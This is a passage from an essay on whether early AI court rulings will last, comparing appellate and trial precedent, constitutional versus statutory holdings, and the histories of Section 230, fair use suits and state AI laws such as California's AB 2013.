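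| *Garcia* (2025) | Federal trial | The parties | Yes on product liability, no on free speech | Settled |
| *Bouck* (2026) | Federal trial | The parties | Yes | The judge dismissed the case on other grounds |

An appeals ruling binds later panels of the same court as well as the judges below. All the court's judges can sit together to overturn it, but Bennett (2023), in *No Such Thing as Circuit Law*, quotes a Supreme Court decision under which such sittings happen "only when extraordinary circumstances exist". A trial ruling is much weaker, since other judges can disagree with it. Solow-Niederman found that similar AI suits cluster in a few places, so the Ninth Circuit may settle more of the questions they raise than any other appeals court.

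If a court misreads a statute, the legislature can correct it. In 2018, for example, Congress removed Section 230's protection from some claims about sex trafficking. But if a court holds that the Constitution forbids a law, passing the law again won't help. The courts must change their view, or the country must amend the Constitution, which normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. According to Sourgens, Hathaway worries that constitutional law has fewer bursts of change than other law and can fail to keep up with society. Sourgens replies that a written constitution is supposed to keep some standards fixed.

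A ruling against California in *xAI v. Bonta* would therefore limit states more than a ruling in its favor. If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013, California can still repeal it, and other states need not copy it. If the court decides that the law violates the First Amendment, all nine states in the circuit would struggle to defend a similar one. The judges are reviewing only the refusal of a preliminary injunction, so they could leave California a chance to bring more evidence. *Garcia* also concerned the First Amendment, but it was a trial court ruling, so no other judge has to share Conway's doubts that chatbot output is speech.

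A ruling also becomes harder to change as more of the law depends on it. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* (Bell, 2013) calls such a ruling "embedded". Courts have built nearly three decades of decisions on *Zeran*. Very little depends on the 2025 rulings yet, so an appeals court could reject them without disturbing much other law.

### Why the early rulings may not last

The fair use cases are the best evidence that early AI rulings bind later ones only loosely. In *Ross*, Judge Bibas revised his own 2023 decision in 2025. Judges Alsup and Chhabria, ruling within two days of each other, disagreed about whether a flood of AI-written books counts as market harm. Law360 reported that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs then cited the divergent rulings when they asked for permission to appeal. Conflict between loosely binding rulings can therefore help bring about a more binding one.

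The narrowing of Section 230 shows that even an entrenched reading can change. Hilbert cites four cases in which judges refused to let technology companies escape responsibility, across four areas of law: Section 230, free speech, product liability and agency law, under which a company answers for those who act on its behalf. If one route closes, an injured person may have another, which limits the damage a single bad precedent can do. Hilbert makes the trend sound firmer than it is, because *Garcia* and *Mobley*, the hiring software case, decided only that claims could go forward. It also took 24 years to get from *Zeran* to *Lemmon*, and *Lemmon* did nothing for people who had already lost.

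Legislatures can move faster. Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination five weeks after xAI sued. The replacement is good evidence that the law can change quickly, but much weaker evidence that early lawsuits have little effect, because the suit probably sped up the change.

Congress could reverse most of the rulings in the table. For example, it could write a rule on AI training into copyright law or specify whether Section 230 covers chatbots. House members from both parties have proposed a federal law on training data, but Wilf-Townsend has little confidence that Congress is responsive at present. An industry that has won in court also only needs to block a new law, which is usually easier than passing one. Congress could have made online services liable for ignoring complaints like Kenneth Zeran's at any time since 1997, but apart from the exception for sex trafficking, it has largely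 kept the court's broad reading of Section 230.
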